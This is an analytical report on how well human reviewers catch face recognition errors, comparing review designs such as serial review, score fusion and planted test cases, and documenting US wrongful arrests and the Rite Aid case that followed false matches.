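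Experience then makes this deference worse, because a reviewer who approves a false match usually hears nothing more about it, while one who stops an honest traveller sees the mistake within minutes. People also find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens, which psychologists call a problem of *vigilance*. In long visual searches, people miss more of the rare targets as time goes on. The officers who monitor British passport gates face the same problem.

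Mueller and colleagues tested how seeing face recognition software's answer affects people looking for rare mismatches. Londoners judged 160 pairs of men's faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed different people. The volunteers rated each pair on their own, then again after seeing the software's answer. The software was right about all 160 pairs, and the volunteers knew it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 saw its similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

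The software improved sensitivity by about the same amount in both groups. Nobody got every answer right, although they could have done so by copying the software. People still relied too little on a nearly perfect machine.

The groups differed in their criterion, with people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaning further towards "same". This affected even the rating they gave before seeing the software's answer. The lean appeared within the first 40 pairs, and they seem to have come to expect another match after a long run of them. Their confidence also rose by a similar amount for every pair. People who saw the score became much more confident only when it was far from the threshold, which is a more sensible use of the machine.

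But a follow-up gives some reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that a bare answer biases people. In it, 111 people judged the same faces without hearing of any software, and their lean towards "same" was not significantly different from that of the group given bare answers. The scarcity of mismatches may have been enough to cause this lean. If so, people would have had the bias even without the bare answer, and the score reduced it.

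The software never made a mistake, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have accepted its wrong answers. Carragher and Hancock did test wrong answers, but half of their pairs were mismatches. Neither experiment measures how often people accept a wrong match when nearly every other match is right, which is what a border agency most needs to know.

### Do volunteers tell us about professionals?

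Most of these results come from people who earned a few pounds or dollars for judging faces online and lost nothing if they were wrong. Some were not paying close attention. In the study of confidence scores, only 14% of participants passed the attention check as the researchers had planned it, but they excluded no one. An officer who knows that a mistake could let a dangerous person through might look more carefully. Mueller and colleagues accept that the biases could be smaller among officials who know the consequences of missing a false document.

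This is a good reason not to apply the percentages to a real checkpoint, but a weaker reason to expect no effect there. The shuffled fingerprint lists affected trained examiners. In an earlier experiment by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their previous judgments after being told falsely that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how easily forensic experts and novices are biased. It found that misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally at a mock crime scene. The last two studies used information about the case rather than a machine's answer, so they support the argument only indirectly.

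The objection also assumes that real users are specialists, but many are not. Passport officers in Australia did no better than students at comparing faces, and a US government review in 2023 found that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 face searches. Those staff may be more like the volunteers than like forensic examiners.

Professional experience could either reduce or increase reliance on the machine's answer. Facial examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should give some protection against a machine's false matches. But Carragher and Hancock point out that years of using an accurate system can build trust in it, which increases reliance. Officers may also be under pressure to solve a case, a possibility that *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* raises for police super-recognisers. The paper reports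 no known earlier research on whether outside information biases super-recognisers.

A fair test would give professionals and volunteers the same task and advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does this with participants from the US Military Academy and the general public, using aircraft instead of faces. Each person classifies ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, then receives a recommendation, sometimes wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. The same design would work for border officers checking passport photographs.

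The closest evidence from officers at work comes from the first independent review of live facial recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police, which Fussey and Murray published in July 2019. According to Computer Weekly, they observed a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach the people the system flagged, including people who were not on the watchlist.

These officers had real responsibilities, which no online experiment can reproduce, but watching them can't show which kind of deference was involved. The alert may have made the faces look more alike, or the officers may have glanced at the pictures and left the comparison to the software. They may also have reasonably thought that talking to the person was the quickest way to check. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the same officers would have decided from the two pictures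 without the alert.

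## Which kinds of human review catch the machine's errors?

The evidence favours reviewers who judge the faces themselves and concentrate on cases where the machine's result is uncertain. A reviewer who only approves or rejects each match can catch most false matches, but will usually turn away many more genuine people.

That common arrangement is called *serial review*. The machine decides first, and a person then accepts or overrules its decision. In *fusion*, the person and the machine each rate the pair without seeing the other's rating, and the system averages the two. Neither has a veto, so a confident rating from either one can outweigh an unsure rating from the other.

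### Serial review of 10,000 matches

The reviewers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues caught 79% of false matches at the strictest setting and rejected 33% of the correct ones. If a machine declared 10,000 matches, 10 of them false, review at those rates would remove about 8 of the false matches but also reject about 3,300 people the machine had matched correctly. The share of correct decisions would fall from 99.9% to about 67%.

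The 33% rate is higher than it would be in ordinary practice because it comes from unusually hard genuine pairs. The table repeats the calculation with lower, invented rates.

| Correct matches rejected | False matches caught | Genuine people rejected | Genuine people rejected per false match caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7.9 | 3,297 | 417 |
| 5% | 7.9 | 500 | 63 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 100 | 13 |
| 0.08% | 7.9 | 8 | 1 |

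A reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if they wrongly reject fewer than about 1 in 1,250 correct matches. Review can still be worthwhile at higher rates. If a false match would send an innocent person to a police cell and a wrong rejection delays someone by two minutes, 63 wrong rejections may be acceptable, but they probably aren't if each one stops a pension.

The table assumes that reviewers reject fewer people because the genuine pairs are easier to judge. If they reject fewer because they answer "same" more readily, they also catch fewer false matches. On pairs as hard as those in the experiment, a reviewer who rejected 5% of genuine pairs would catch about 34% of false matches, and one who rejected 1% would catch about 14%. An agency that tells its staff to avoid rejecting genuine customers may therefore lose most of the protection that human review provides.

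### Why averaging two judgments can beat both

Each judge's rating of a pair contains some information about whether the faces match and some random error. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the person and the machine use the same scale and their ratings are equally noisy, the sensitivity of the average is:

d′ of the average = (d′ of the person + d′ of the machine) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

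Here r is the correlation between the two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The table gives the result for a machine with a d′ of 3.

| Person's d′ | Average, unrelated errors (r = 0) | Average, partly shared errors (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.24 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.31 |

A person with a d′ of 2 is clearly worse than this machine, but averaging their judgments improves on the machine's result if their errors are unrelated. If their errors are partly shared, averaging makes the result slightly worse. In general, for averaging to help, the weaker judge needs at least 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity when errors are unrelated, and 73% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5. If r is 1, averaging can't help.

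The two judges need to be similarly accurate because their ratings count equally. If their errors are unrelated and the machine's rating counts three times as much as the person's, even the person with a d′ of 1 raises the combined d′ a little, from 3 to 3.16. But an agency has to know how accurate each person is before it can choose the weights.

### The 2018 result

Much of fusion's reputation comes from the 2018 test of examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms on 20 difficult pairs. Phillips and colleagues converted each algorithm's similarity scores to the seven-point scale people used, then averaged them with one examiner's ratings. The median examiner alone had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93.

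| Algorithm | AUC alone | Averaged with one examiner |
|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | 0.68 | No better than the examiner alone |
| From 2016 | 0.76 | About as good as two examiners |
| From 2017, weaker | 0.85 | About as good as two examiners |
| From 2017, stronger | 0.96 | Better than two examiners, with a median AUC of 1.0 |

A median of 1.0 means at least half of the examiners made no ranking errors once the researchers added the strongest algorithm. They suggest this worked better than pairing two examiners because people and software have different strengths and weaknesses.

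The result is now mainly of historical interest. Two commercial systems have since separated the same 20 pairs perfectly, so an examiner could not improve on their performance on that test.

Barragan and colleagues also question such results because studies of fusion had not separated the two kinds of error. The gains probably came mostly from people recognizing genuine matches that the software missed, rather than from people spotting lookalikes.

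### When does adding a person help?

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tried to predict which people would improve a machine's decisions. They reused data from two earlier tests. In the first, 73 people had 30 seconds to judge each of 84 face pairs, half of which showed the same person. They were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people who had attended a professional meeting on face identification. The researchers partnered them with the 2015 algorithm from the table above, which did much better on these easier pairs (AUC 0.947). The second was the 2018 test, with all 184 participants and the stronger 2017 algorithm.

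For every possible pair, the researchers averaged the two partners' ratings and subtracted the better partner's AUC from the AUC of the average. A positive result meant that the pair beat both of its members. The benefit shrank steadily as the gap in accuracy between the partners grew, with a correlation of −0.90 for people paired with the machine in the first test and −0.85 in the second. Pairs of people showed the same pattern, whether the better partner was good or poor at the task. The researchers call this the *proximal accuracy rule*, which is to combine two judgments only when the judges are about equally accurate.

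They then looked for the largest gap between a person's AUC and the machine's at which the person's answer was still worth including. Their procedure averaged the two answers if the gap was no larger than a set cut-off, and otherwise used the machine's answer alone. The best cut-off was 0.092 in the first test, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still help a machine with an AUC of 0.947. In the second test it was 0.188, which allowed people with AUCs as low as 0.770 to be included.

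These cut-offs roughly agree with the formula for averaging. If a person's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the formula requires the person to have at least 41% of the machine's sensitivity, measured as d′, to be useful. The weakest useful person had about 65% in the first test and 43% in the second.

| Arrangement | Average AUC, first test | Average AUC, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
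| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the cut-off averaged with it | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People in the best possible pairs, no machine | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| People in random pairs, no machine | 0.946 | 0.874 |

Pairing everyone with the machine was risky. In the first test it raised the average score, but 18 of the 73 partnerships (24.66%) did worse than the machine alone, and the worst scored 0.874. In the second test it lowered the average below the machine's own score. Choosing which people to include removed most of that risk, because the machine replaced anyone who was too weak.

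However, the advantage of selection is partly built into the method. A very large cut-off includes everyone and a very small one leaves the machine almost alone, so the best cut-off for a set of data is almost certain to do at least as well as either extreme on that same data. An agency would have to measure its staff on one set of faces, then check on another set whether the chosen partnerships were better.

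Both algorithms are also old. If human and machine errors are unrelated, the formula implies that simple averaging would improve on a machine with an AUC of 0.999 only when the person's AUC is above about 0.90. The median examiner in 2018 was above that threshold, while the median student, at 0.68, was far below it. If people and software share some of their errors, the person's AUC would have to be even higher.

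AUC is also limited here because it measures how well ratings rank pairs, regardless of threshold. Border systems use thresholds set so that only one in many thousands of different-person pairs should reach them. Finding the equivalent threshold for an averaged score would take an enormous number of human ratings, and the study doesn't attempt it.

### Hiding the machine's answer

A cheaper reform keeps serial review but asks the reviewer to judge the faces before seeing the machine's decision. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 86 volunteers and a machine that was correct on 92.5% of face pairs. In one block, the volunteers saw the machine's answer beside the faces. In another, they answered first and saw the machine's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds.

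Volunteers were 93.17% accurate when they judged first, slightly above the machine, and about 92.3% accurate when they could see its answer from the start. The difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy also doesn't show what happened to the machine's mistakes. The table is calculated from the published percentages, and its first row uses the volunteers' initial answers.

| When people saw the machine's answer | Machine's wrong answers that survived | Machine's correct answers overruled |
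|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 26% | 10.6% |
| After disagreeing with it | 38% | 4.3% |
| From the start | 28% | 6.0% |

Volunteers who judged before seeing the machine's answer disagreed with about three-quarters of its mistakes, but some abandoned their correct judgment once the answer appeared. For the other quarter, the volunteer had made the same mistake as the machine, so the system reported no disagreement. In total, more of the machine's errors went uncorrected than when volunteers could see its answer throughout.

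Each volunteer saw only three wrong answers per block, so these percentages are rough. Still, an agency worried about false matches should probably not let reviewers change their first answers after seeing the machine's. It could record each first answer and send every disagreement with the machine to someone else. Reviewers would then also dispute about one in ten of the machine's correct answers, and someone would have to resolve those cases.

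Letting people decide when to consult the machine did no better. In another of the experiments, 80 volunteers could press a key to see the machine's answer, and did so on 27% of pairs. They mostly asked when they were unsure, then followed the answer even when it was wrong. Another 77 volunteers could ask for a similarity score in addition to the machine's answer. They seem to have asked when they already doubted the answer, and they rejected more correct answers as a result.

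Reviewers' beliefs about the machine's accuracy also matter. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje and colleagues showed 94 people answers from a single algorithm but described it as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. People followed it less when told it was 70% accurate. Understating a system's accuracy might therefore make staff more vigilant, but they would also overrule more of its correct answers. An employer could hardly keep up the deception for long.

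Review time is simpler to change. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people in a hurry rely more on the machine, so hiding its answer will achieve little if reviewers have only a few seconds for each face.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A system can use two thresholds. It accepts pairs that score above the upper one, refuses pairs that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

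Suppose a gate automatically accepts only travellers who reach the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million, and sends those who reach only the threshold for 1 in 1,000 to an officer. The four algorithms that Edakoth and colleagues tested missed at most 1% of genuine pairs at either threshold, so at most 10,000 of a million honest travellers would fall below the upper one. If all 10,000 fell between the two thresholds and officers accepted 67% of them, 6,700 people would pass who would otherwise have been refused. About one in every 1,000 impostors with randomly chosen passports would also be sent to an officer, who would have roughly a 91% chance of stopping that person.

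An officer who reviewed every match at the gate would have to look at about a million pairs for a much smaller return. The estimate of 6,700 is probably too high, though, because the 67% comes from genuine pairs just above the upper threshold, and those below it are likely to be harder to judge.

Sending only doubtful cases to people has a serious weakness, because lookalikes, twins and good morphs can score above the upper threshold, where no person will see them. It therefore mainly helps honest travellers. It is also less suited to police watchlists, where lowering the threshold to create a middle band would flag more innocent passers-by for review by an officer, who could mistakenly stop them.

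### Planting known errors

In *You shall not pass*, a study of how people detect fake identity documents, participants made more errors on the rarer kind of pair, whether mismatches or matches made up 20% of the total.

An agency could slip false matches with known answers into the reviewers' work. If 10 of 10,000 matches in the actual caseload are false, adding about 1,100 planted ones would raise the share of false matches from 0.1% to 10% and add 11% to the workload. The higher share should make reviewers more willing to answer "different". That would probably also lead them to reject more genuine people, so the agency would need to count those rejections too.

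The study of rare mismatches supports the reasoning behind planted errors, but it didn't test whether planting them improves detection at work. A stronger reason to plant errors is to measure how many reviewers catch. An agency ordinarily doesn't know how many false matches its staff approve, because the mistakes go undiscovered. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of 79% to within about eight percentage points, and with enough of them it could compare reviewers, shifts and groups of travellers. The planted pairs would have to be ones the software really confuses, since pairs that are easy to tell apart would test only whether reviewers were paying attention.

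### Who should review, and how many?

The evidence for selecting skilled people is stronger than that for most workflow changes. In the 2018 test, 35% of examiners beat the strongest algorithm, compared with 23% of super-recognisers and 13% of reviewers.

Accuracy shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing reviewers. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and lean strongly towards "same person", while examiners are slow, careful and neutral. The super-recognisers' style may be useful for picking a suspect out of a crowd, but a person who leans towards "same" is badly suited to catching false matches.

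The difference also matters for fusion. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners use the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' ratings cluster at the confident ends. Suppose the machine rates a pair at −1, leaning towards "different". A super-recogniser's wrong +3 would raise the average to +1, or "same", whereas an examiner's wrong +1 would raise it only to 0.

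With two reviewers, an agency can choose between catching more false matches and rejecting fewer correct ones. Suppose each reviewer catches 79% of false matches and rejects 5% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. These are the results for the same 10,000 matches.

| Rule | False matches caught, out of 10 | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7.9 | 500 |
| Reject if either reviewer objects | 9.6 | 974 |
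| Reject only if both object | 6.2 | 25 |

The last rule gives up fewer than two of the catches and spares 475 genuine people. Real reviewers would gain less, because a close lookalike tends to fool both of them.

The experiments also give reasons to choose the pair carefully. Averaging the judgments of two super-recognisers raised their median AUC from 0.83 to 0.98 in 2018, but averaging those of ten students reached only 0.88, below the median examiner working alone. In the 2025 study, random pairs did far worse than the best possible pairs. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams both outperformed untrained people when one of the faces wore a mask, so teams can also help with poor images.

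The two reviewers can eventually share their judgments. Phillips and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who discussed a pair gained about as much as people whose separate ratings were averaged. But a second reviewer who only countersigns the first reviewer's decision is in the same position as a reviewer looking at the machine's answer.

### Choosing an algorithm for its visible errors

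A buyer could also choose software whose false matches are easier for people to spot. At the rates Edakoth and colleagues found for four algorithms, 16% of the hardest false matches would remain after review with the best algorithm and 29% with the worst.

That benefit is worth having, but halving the number of false matches would do slightly more good, even if the remaining errors were as hard to spot as the worst algorithm's. Errors that are easy to spot help only if reviewers look for them. Carragher and Hancock found that volunteers who had seen the machine's answer often left even its obvious mistakes uncorrected. A buyer who chooses an algorithm because its errors are easy to spot should therefore also hide its answers from reviewers.

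### Should the reviewer go?

When a machine is much more accurate than its reviewers and they see its answers, review often makes decisions worse than the machine's own. This happened in experiments by Mueller and colleagues and by Carragher and Hancock, who call the human operator "a limiting factor". Reviewers cost money and delay people, and their presence can persuade managers and the public that someone is catching the errors. An agency with a fixed budget might protect more people by buying better software and raising the threshold.

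This is a good argument against employing someone to glance at two photographs and press "approve". It is a weaker argument against having any person in the system, because people can do more than compare faces. Howard and colleagues point out that people can also decide when automated matching is inappropriate and deal with the cases it can't process. A traveller can tell an officer about recent surgery, a twin, or a database record with somebody else's photograph. The officer can then ask for another document or take a better picture. This gives the officer evidence the machine didn't have, and two judges are least likely to make the same mistake when they use different evidence.

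Context can also mislead reviewers, as the random biographical details did in the experiment by Stewart and Kukucka. A reviewer needs information relevant to the comparison, such as the age of a photograph or the cause of a scar. A candidate's criminal record doesn't affect how closely his face resembles the one in the picture, so the reviewer doesn't need to see it until after the comparison.

The remaining reason for keeping a person is accountability. Unlike software, a reviewer can explain a decision to a complainant and be dismissed for carelessness. In fusion, no single person has made the decision. But it is unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for errors she had four seconds to find, or for matches she had no real power to refuse. An agency that keeps a reviewer for accountability has to give her the time and authority to disagree, and accept that she will sometimes overrule the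 machine when it was right.

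## What has happened when staff acted on a false match?

Police in the United States have jailed innocent people for as long as six months after face searches falsely matched them. In the best-documented cases, a detective saw the match before the arrest, and often a witness, prosecutor or judge also approved the next step. These cases are therefore evidence about weak human review, not about systems that run without it.

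Police arrested the wrong man after a false match in two early cases, and later cases followed a similar pattern. In February 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after an officer compared the pictures and accepted the software's match. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he could prove he had been miles from the crime. In January 2020, Detroit police held Robert Williams for about 30 hours after a false match and a photo lineup. Both cases appear in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, filed over a later arrest in Florida.

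### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother living in Tennessee, at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud in a state she says she had never visited.

Security cameras at several banks in the Fargo area had recorded a woman who used a fake identity card. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case and ran the photograph on the fake card through their own face recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. West Fargo police gave her name to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had also used the surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained the mistake at a press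 conference covered in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He pointed out that a person who uses a fake card isn't necessarily the person pictured on it.

The software may not have made an error. If a forger had copied Lipps's picture onto the card, a match with her would have been correct, but it would not have shown who walked into the bank. In that case, a stricter threshold or a better algorithm would not have helped. Someone needed to ask which picture West Fargo had searched with, and then compare Lipps with the woman on the video.

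Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that the two differed in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She also alleges that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, did not investigate properly before asking for a warrant. Bank records finally cleared her by showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest. By then she had lost her home and her car.

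Fargo's police are not responsible for all of those days. Lipps spent the first months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. FindLaw, a legal information site, attributes the long wait to her attempt to contest extradition. Zibolski has also pointed out that the state's attorney's office applied for the warrant and a judge found probable cause. But if neither knew which photograph West Fargo had used, their approval added little to the detective's.

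West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody. They told MPR News that they did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest in their own case.

The police corrected their account of the case only after Angela Lipps had been released. In mid-March 2026, Fargo police chief Zibolski was still defending the investigation and said the police did not know "what, if any, her level of involvement is", according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that the department had at first said its detectives used a tool from the state's intelligence centre. On 19 March, 85 days after Lipps's release, Zibolski learned what had really happened. He then apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation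 was still open. He told KFGO (2026) that he had found no malicious or intentional conduct, and suggested "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight".

Fargo then issued five temporary rules, which Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists. Only the criminal investigation division may use face recognition, a unit commander must approve each case and track each submission, and detectives may use only state or federal bodies for searches, never another police department's system. These rules would have stopped this search from reaching a Fargo detective, but none of them requires a detective to find other evidence before seeking a warrant.

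Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### A "93% match" in Jacksonville Beach

The ACLU's Florida lawsuit describes an investigation in much more detail, though only from one side. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

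The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent the pictures to nearby agencies. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a face recognition program had found, in the words of O'Connell's notes, "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon. Dillon was a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

That number was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. Its value as evidence depended partly on how many people the program had searched. The sheriff's office has access to a Florida system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the sergeant used that system, even a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 38 false matches per search. The ACLU believes that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores.

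O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied everything and offered to cooperate. The investigation then found several reasons to doubt the match, but according to the ACLU, the warrant application left them out.

| What O'Connell knew or could see | What the warrant application contained |
|---|---|
| The restaurant's manager called the suspect a regular customer | Nothing about this, or about Dillon living over 300 miles away |
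| Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles over three days | Nothing |
| Dillon had denied involvement and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Nothing |
| The search pictures were poor photographs of a screen | The "93% match", with no mention of picture quality |
| The manager had been busy and had not followed the whole incident | A statement that her description was similar to the victim's |

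Some of these facts are weaker evidence than others. A man can travel without his own car passing a plate reader, and guilty people also deny accusations. The suspect being a regular customer is harder to reconcile with guilt, since few people would regularly drive 300 miles to the same McDonald's. The scar was also easy to check against the footage.

A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent a night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, about ten months after the match.

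Jacksonville Beach police said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether a warrant goes forward. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, who is a defendant, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system, said that its results "are never 'matches'" and that it was wrong to arrest someone solely on that basis.

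The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has since faced criticism for arresting Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, in a car theft case. According to the ACLU, the office relied on a wrong search result. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

### How a witness can repeat the software's mistake

O'Connell had a second piece of evidence. In January 2024, another officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. The warrant application presented her choice as agreeing with the software's result.

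The software had chosen Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage. Police usually fill the rest of a lineup with people who resemble their suspect. If the suspect is an innocent lookalike, the others resemble him, and he is still likely to be the one who looks most like the criminal. An honest witness with an imperfect memory will tend to pick him because of that resemblance, as the software did.

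An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the real criminal from a lineup 70% of the time, and 10% of the time picks an innocent suspect whom police found through an anonymous tip. A guilty suspect is seven times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so if police had put the chance of guilt at 50%, the identification raises it to about 88%. Now suppose police found the innocent suspect through a face search, and his resemblance to the criminal leads witnesses to pick him 50% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.4, and the identification raises the chance of guilt from 50% to only about 58%. A detective who doesn't allow for the search will still put it at about 88%.

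The ACLU goes further and argues that such an identification "merely repeats" the match, which is a little too strong. A witness who says the lookalike is "not him" has given police useful information, and one who knows the criminal well may notice differences that a blurred picture hides. But police still need evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone locations or payment records. The ACLU believes that the man in the McDonald's ordered through an app or website, and that nobody asked the restaurant for the account details.

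More than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU knows of involved a witness who picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. In some others, including Parks's, an officer confirmed the match by looking at the matched picture. The same problem applies to officers as to witnesses, and an officer who knows the software's answer also tends to move towards it, as volunteers did in the laboratory.

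In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking, and she spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). A search using gas station video had led police to put an old photograph of her in a lineup, and the victim picked her. In a brief in her case, the ACLU (2024) called an identification based solely on a search result "inherently suggestive". The judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, finding that the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out. Her lawyer planned to appeal, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

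Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the ruling of November 2026

The Kentucky case had no such witness, according to the plaintiff. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, using what appeared to be a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and the man left. Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, searched for a match using a still from the bank's camera.

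The search returned two different men, according to the newsletter post *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), which is a weaker source than a court record. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and appeared in an old booking photograph. The other had a Facebook profile. At least one match had to be wrong, and the lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. Osorio alleges that he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

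Police arrested Osorio in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that the arrest violated department policy, which treats face recognition only as a source of leads.

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), relaying Reuters, quotes him as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he reached his conclusion.

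Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He argued for *qualified immunity*, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law, but the judge declined to grant it at this stage of the lawsuit, when a judge considers whether the plaintiff's allegations would amount to a violation if true. The ruling therefore doesn't establish what Kilmer did.

Woodruff lost her case after a witness had picked her, while Osorio's could proceed because he alleged that the match was the only evidence against him. The cases had different judges and different facts, but they suggest that a contaminated lineup might protect a police officer in court even if it does little to prevent a mistake about the suspect.

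### How common are these arrests?

Nobody knows how often staff have acted on a false match. The 15 known American cases came to light usually because the person sued or spoke to a reporter, which can take years. Maryland police obtained a warrant for Kimberlee Williams after a face search, and she was arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021. She had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*. Her case became public only in April 2026.

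The known cases are also probably not typical. Lipps, Dillon, Richardson, Osorio and Kimberlee Williams all lived far from the crime, which made it easier to prove that police had the wrong person. Someone who lived nearby and was home alone at the time might never be able to prove it. That person may plead guilty or go to prison, and the case would not be counted as a false match. In 2015, for instance, Jacksonville detectives used a face search to arrest Willie Allen Lynch over a fifty-dollar drug sale. He maintained that the match was false, but he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it.

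Researchers would also need to know how many searches police run and how many lead to arrests to calculate an error rate from these cases, and departments rarely publish either number. Researchers also can't use the cases to measure the effect of unequal false match rates. Robert Williams, Parks, Woodruff and Osorio are all Black. Tests of the algorithms would lead us to expect this pattern, but the racial mix of the people police search for could also produce it.

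Police argue that the technology is valuable as long as they treat a result as a lead. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) describes it as a way to investigate crime better and increase public safety, and adds that a result does not by itself establish probable cause. Good evidence supports the claim that the technology is valuable. In the British laboratory test, the police database software nearly always ranked the right person first if that person was in the gallery. London's Metropolitan Police, which uses live cameras, reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and only ten false alerts from more than three million faces.

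A wrong lead does little harm if a detective checks it and drops it, as West Fargo's decision not to charge anyone suggests. But Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation as showing that officers routinely skip the checks and arrest the most likely match. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of the technology, and the claim that this is routine is hard to test without a count of the leads that officers investigated and discarded. Still, Jacksonville Beach and Florence both had written policies that described matches as leads, so a written policy is not enough to ensure that officers check them.

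### Shop staff and the Rite Aid watchlist

In shops, an assistant may have to review a match on a phone within seconds. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers with a watchlist of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, and alerted store employees when it found a match.

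The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, partly because the company had filled the watchlist with poor pictures from security cameras and phones. Employees followed customers around, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely at stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

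Staff in a single store could not catch some of these errors. In one case, the system sent more than 900 alerts over five days for the same person on the watchlist, in more than 130 stores across the country. Nobody could have visited all those stores in that time, but each employee saw only a few of the alerts, and any one of them might have been right. Head office could have spotted the pattern at once, but according to the FTC the company had no procedure for tracking false matches.

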